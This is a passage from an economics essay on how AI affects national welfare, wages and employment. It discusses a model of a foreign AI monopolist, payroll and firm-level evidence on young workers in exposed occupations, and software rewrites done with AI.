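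A single foreign company supplies the AI. It charges a usage fee for each unit a firm produces and an access fee that each firm pays regardless of size. The company can't set these fees too high, because firms can always go back to employing people. That option becomes more attractive as other firms adopt AI, since the workers they dismiss push wages down. The supplier usually earns the most by setting its fees just low enough that firms keep using AI.

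The effect on the country's standard of living is the product of three ratios:

*W<sub>AI</sub>/W<sub>0</sub> = (m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>AI</sub>)<sup>α</sup> × (N<sub>AI</sub>/N<sub>0</sub>)<sup>α/(σ−1)</sup> × Y<sub>AI</sub>/Y<sub>0</sub>*

Here *W* is national welfare, *m* is the cost of producing one unit in the sector that uses AI, *N* is the number of firms in that sector, and *Y* is the income left in the country after paying the supplier. The subscript 0 marks the values without AI. People spend a share *α* of their income on the sector, and *σ* measures how readily they swap one firm's product for another's. Cheaper production raises welfare. Having fewer firms lowers welfare because people have less choice, and fees lower it because the money goes abroad.

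For an invented example, suppose people spend half their income on the sector that uses AI, and *σ* is 3. Skilled and unskilled workers are equally numerous. AI replaces all the unskilled work in the sector and four-fifths of the skilled work, and running it costs a tenth of what production cost before. Each firm also pays a licence fee to its own government, which shares the money equally among households. In the last column, the foreign supplier's access fee equals the licence fee, which is close to its most profitable choice. Solving the model's equations gives these results, with every value set to 100 before AI:

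| | No AI | AI sold at cost | AI from a monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing a unit | 100 | 23 | 71 |
| Number of firms | 100 | 103 | 46 |
| National income | 100 | 103 | 91 |
| National welfare | 100 | 217 | 89 |
| Unskilled workers' living standard | 100 | 177 | 84 |

The AI is equally capable in the last two columns. When competition keeps its price at cost, even the displaced workers are much better off, because the things they buy have become much cheaper. When a monopolist sells it, production still costs 29 percent less than before, but more than half of the firms close, and the country exports goods worth over a third of its income.

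National welfare falls when the lost variety and income outweigh the cost savings. This is more likely if fees are high, the money doesn't return to the country, and displaced workers produce little in their new jobs. Firms adopt AI anyway because no firm considers its own effect on wages or where the fees go.

Raising the price of AI a little doesn't bring the lost jobs back either, because a firm in this model automates the work or doesn't. Displaced workers can therefore face both lower wages and higher prices for what they buy. Regulating only one of the fees also has a limited effect. If the government in the example banned the access fee, the supplier would raise its usage fee by about half. National welfare would return to roughly 100, but the supplier would still take almost all the gain from AI.

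Athey and Scott Morton note that the model also approximates a country that produces its own AI but whose AI profits don't circulate widely. A worker in Ohio who owns no shares may gain as little from a Californian company's profits as a worker in Portugal. The model's weakest assumption, for now, is that there is only one AI supplier. In late 2026, several laboratories had similar capabilities and open-weight models were not far behind, so the AI market looked more like a competitive one than a monopoly. If customers become locked in, the last column will be a better guide. Athey and Scott Morton also concede that limiting suppliers' profits too severely could reduce their incentive to develop better AI.

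### Where the compute and the profits are

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their database of large AI systems, and China about 15 percent. These shares are approximate because the database covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The shares are also based on where the machines were, not who owned them, so a data centre in Norway would count as Norwegian even if an American company owned it and took the profits home.

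Investment is even more lopsided. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out spending by the Chinese state. The profits from chips reach a few more countries. TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers of memory chips, are South Korean. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, using optics from Zeiss in Germany. Shareholders elsewhere also receive some of the money. Anyone with a brokerage account or a suitable pension fund can own part of Nvidia, which returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in a single quarter, though this does little for people without savings.

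Countries that earn money from office work for foreign customers could end up paying for imported AI while losing the exports it replaces. Athey and Scott Morton mention call centres as a trade that may shrink. Manidis and Roberts go further and predict that work that would have developed poor countries will instead become profit booked in New York. They expect citizenship rules and professional licences to protect workers in rich countries, while workers elsewhere lose both their jobs and the chance to emigrate to better ones. This is only a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible, because a company can stop buying services from Bangalore without dismissing anyone at home.

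Garicano and Saa-Requejo recommend that countries outside the United States and China jointly pay for an open-weight model one or two steps behind the best. In the terms of the NBER model, this would give every firm another alternative to the foreign supplier, which would limit the fees the supplier could charge. One reader thought the plan contradicted the rest of their essay, and argued that if laboratories are competing unprofitably, Europe should leave them to it and support companies that use their models.

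The reader is right as long as the competition continues. The shared model would be insurance in case it ends, because a country that has let its own skills and firms disappear will find it hard to build an alternative once the price has gone up.

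## Has skilled work started to leave human workers?

Company accounts show who earns money from AI, but not whether people are losing work to it. If delamination had begun, employers would be hiring fewer people for the most valuable intellectual jobs and paying them less, while output in those fields kept growing. Drug firms, for example, would be bringing more molecules to trial with fewer, lower-paid chemists. Workers' share of national income would also be falling. Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own. Chemists' pay also falls when universities train too many chemists, and the American labour share was falling long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

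### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in total, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divides them into fifths.

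| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All workers | +6% |

For every 100 young people in jobs exposed to AI in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, and dismissals did not rise.

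The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, while employment has held steady or grown in occupations where they mostly use it as an assistant. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no reason a general slump in office hiring would follow this pattern.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the shortfall is among beginners. Experienced workers, who do more of the valuable work, have kept their jobs, much as Ide and Talamàs's model predicts for a basic AI.

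The main objection is that much of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. In a reply published by Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point out that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was seven months old and few firms could have reorganised around it. A shorter version, Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, adds that vacancies in the most exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest group fastest, because older groups gain members as people age into them, while the group aged 22–25 depends on new graduates finding jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the decline to before the chatbot's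 release.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that rising interest rates, the usual alternative explanation, poorly explain the fall in entry-level hiring, because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. They accept that exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the gap was still widening in 2026, which is hard to explain as a correction to the pandemic boom.

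Education is a more difficult problem for the study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percent to 9. This may be because the pandemic damaged students' education and employers noticed. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the comparison hides part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

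ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percent, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 percent at ADP's clients. But within professional, information and financial services the two figures are close, at 21 and 23 percent. The difference comes mostly from education, health and public administration. The payroll result therefore holds up fairly well in the industries that matter most to the delamination hypothesis.

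### Unemployment and job advertisements

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied Americans aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike in unemployment, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 points for the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for the least exposed.

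Unemployment is a poor test of this hypothesis, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now serves coffee counts as employed. Skilled work could move from people to AI for years without raising unemployment, as long as less skilled jobs were available.

European evidence looks similar to the American payroll data. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment is no different at firms that use AI heavily than at other firms. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that employment is falling among people starting careers in exposed jobs but is stable overall.

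Some of the steepest falls are in job advertisements. According to The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026), postings in the City of London for corporate lawyers, software developers and management consultants have dropped from the hundreds to double digits. Those are well-paid intellectual jobs, so the drop is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. But employers advertise to replace or add staff, so postings can fall even when firms keep all the lawyers they have.

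### Pay and the labour share

Base pay has hardly responded to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar trends in exposed and unexposed jobs, although people who stayed with one employer got slightly smaller rises if their jobs were exposed. The pay records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. If a bank halved a senior analyst's bonus, her recorded pay would not change. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most skilled workers, where delamination would do the most damage.

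*Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports economist Torsten Slok's theory that AI is squeezing wages without reducing the number of jobs. The payroll records show the reverse for base pay. Freelancers have no fixed salary, so their earnings can change faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online marketplace where, four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. In another study, demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

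Averages can also hide opposite trends. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Johnston and Makridis in which employment and total pay rose in American sectors more exposed to AI, but fell where AI directly replaced workers.

Job losses as large as those in the payroll study would barely move the labour share. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 in that group is therefore at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs. If the whole economy matched the sample, and everyone affected earned average pay and found no other work, the labour share would fall from 60 percent of GDP to about 59.3. The real effect would be smaller, since young people earn less than average and many of them found other jobs.

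Profits could easily have a larger effect on the labour share. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, at an annual rate, is about $261 billion, or 0.9 percent of a $28 trillion economy, though the company earned some of that abroad. For now, then, a falling labour share would be stronger evidence of concentration than of displacement.

### Firms that pay for AI

Rankings of occupations by their exposure to AI are informed guesses about which jobs AI affects. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) compared two rankings that economists widely use and found that they agree on only about half of the jobs in the most exposed fifth. Data on which firms use AI and what happens to their staff would be better evidence.

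*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied 21,559 American companies, comparing those that had started paying for AI with similar ones that started later. It used AI spending records from Ramp, a payments company, and staff numbers that Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles.

| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
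| Average staff before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Effect on total staff over two years | +10.2% | No clear change |
| Effect on entry-level staff | +12.0% | No clear change |

The heavy spenders added engineers, salespeople, customer-service staff and managers, and employed about 5 percent more scientists. These increases don't look like skilled work leaving human workers.

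But the heavy spenders employed only about 44,000 people in total before adoption, while the light spenders, where nothing clearly changed, employed about 17 times as many. The gains were concentrated in the information sector. In three of the 11 earlier months the researchers checked, the heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed from those of the comparison firms, which suggests the two groups weren't perfectly matched. Many adopters are start-ups with venture capital, and a start-up that has just raised money tends to buy software and hire people at the same time. It may also take customers from a rival, which then hires fewer people.

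By contrast, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 fell further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms did, by 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. The study combined an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. The gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Employment was 25 percent below its earlier trend in AI-exposed occupations, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Wages did not change.

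Small American firms that spent heavily on AI grew faster than expected, while small Danish firms that used it grew more slowly. The Danish register is better data than online profiles, and it covers ordinary businesses as well as technology start-ups. However, firms often try new technology during a growth spurt, and their growth would later slow even if AI had no effect. The Danish survey also provides little information about how much each firm relied on AI. Neither result can be extended to a whole economy. Bonin and colleagues attributed only about a quarter of the job losses in Denmark's AI-exposed industries to firms adopting AI, and found no visible effect on national employment.

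### What employers report and expect

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. They apparently expected about half of the productivity gain to reduce employment rather than raise output. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

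American executives expect somewhat larger cuts, of 1.2 percent over three years, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank. Their firms are increasing AI spending by half this year, to about $2,000 per employee. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues found that finance chiefs expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, with large firms cutting jobs and small ones adding them. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so people making these forecasts may be underestimating it.

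Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question. Kharazian and colleagues report that the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses put the figure between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cites more recent Census figures of a quarter. The Atlanta Fed's survey had already found 78 percent in November 2025. The Census figure gives every business equal weight, and most businesses are small. Weighting by employment raises its estimate for last winter from 18 to 32 percent. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, from using AI to produce goods or services to using it for any purpose, so some of the apparent growth since early 2025 comes from the new wording.

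In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. If AI had already taken over much of their intellectual work, more of them would presumably have noticed the savings.

### Software

Any separation should appear first in programming. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 percent of American workers but accounted for more than a third of the questions people put to Claude in early 2025, according to figures that Crane and Soto cite. Tawil reports that top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have almost entirely automated their coding.

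Two projects from 2026 show how much software one engineer can now rewrite with AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running web software, from one programming language to another. The program had about 535,000 lines. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, on the site Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of that work with a team's support. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

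Suppose the team would have had five engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, working for 18 months. The old way would have cost $1.5 million, all of it for people. The new way cost about $178,000, excluding the supporting team, and two-thirds of that went on AI. If most software work changed this way, the money would move from programmers to AI companies, much as the hypothesis describes.

A rewrite is an unusually favourable case, though, because the old program specifies exactly what the new one must do, and tests can compare the two. GitHub might also never have paid $1.5 million for the rewrite, in which case the AI took nobody's job. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have always made software cheaper and increased demand for it, so the number of developers has grown. If AI halves the labour in each program, employment won't fall as long as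 customers want at least twice as many programs.

So far, demand has not grown quite fast enough to keep hiring at its old pace. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, find that the number of American coders grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown came from a slump in the industries that employ them. To exclude that effect, they estimated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff. Growth was still about 3 percentage points a year slower than before. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9 percent fewer coding jobs than if the old trend had continued.

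This is good evidence that something happened to programmers in particular, but the timing is the only evidence that AI was the cause. The estimate may also exaggerate the loss of programming work, because an accountant who now writes her own software with AI doesn't count as a programmer.

Junior programmers have suffered most of the harm, but the evidence on their pay is mixed. In the ADP data, developers aged 22–25 got somewhat larger pay rises than older ones after ChatGPT, perhaps because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. In Kharazian's study, the number of entry-level engineers rose by about 6 percent at companies that spent heavily on AI. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) treat software as the best available test of fears about AI and jobs, because AI is most capable there.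 Programmers have not disappeared, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but Crane and Soto measured a real slowdown.

### Researchers who move to AI companies

AI companies have automated much of their own coding, but they still pay people very large sums. Tawil compares the pay of leading AI researchers to that of star athletes. An OpenAI researcher uses about $600 of AI on an average day, or $150,000 over 250 working days. The company would be unlikely to spend that much on a researcher's tools if it thought the tools could do the work without her.

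High pay at AI companies draws talented people out of other fields. Suppose the statistician at the drug firm leaves for an AI laboratory that triples her salary. In employment data she counts as a success, since she still has skilled work and earns more. But the drug firm has lost her and may rent a model to do her work. Her former colleagues may be paid more because statisticians are scarcer. So valuable intellectual work can move into AI companies while people still do it, and pay in exposed professions can rise at the same time.

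Abramovitch guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic employ more former quantitative traders than any trading firm, which suggests that this is already happening in finance. The numbers are probably small relative to the whole workforce but could matter a great deal in a field that depends on a few hundred exceptional people. Start-ups built around AI compete for some of the same people. Studies cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these firms are smaller than other start-ups and employ more technical and senior staff.

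### Slow adoption and ordinary technology

AI can do far more than most firms use it for. Kharazian and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found AI could in theory help with 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks, but people were noticeably using it for only 33 percent. In an OpenAI test that Tawil describes, experts judged a model's work on professional tasks as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. Yet in March 2026 the best system completed only about 4 percent of a set of freelance projects that would each take a person several days. Models have improved a lot since then, but firms take time to respond, partly because people still have to check much of the work.

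This delay could hide a large effect. Suppose every firm that adopts AI ends up with 11 percent fewer staff than it would have had without it, as the small Danish firms did. If adopters employ 5 percent of all workers, total employment falls by about half a percent, which economists could easily miss. If adopters come to employ 60 percent, the same effect removes 6.6 percent of jobs, even if AI has not improved. The change could also be sudden, as in the *Organizing Intelligence* example where all the specialists lose their jobs at a single point.

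The delay also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", whose large effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. On this view, firms that are unsure what AI can do hire fewer beginners for a few years, keep their experienced staff, and then find new work for people to do. According to Fairlie and Wu, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now. Either the first stage of delamination or the gradual adoption of a normal technology could produce the employment figures of 2026.

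If AI is an ordinary technology, the damage should stay mostly among junior workers and eventually fade, whereas under delamination it should spread to experienced ones. There are faint signs of this spread among workers aged 26–30. In one of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' two samples, their employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 7 percent behind that in the least exposed fifth. In the other sample the gap is 5 percent, which is small enough that it could be chance. However, the 24-year-olds whom firms didn't hire in 2023 are now 27, so the gap would reach older workers even if AI did no further damage. A clearer sign would be firms dismissing experienced staff, or cutting the pay of those they keep, while producing as much as before.
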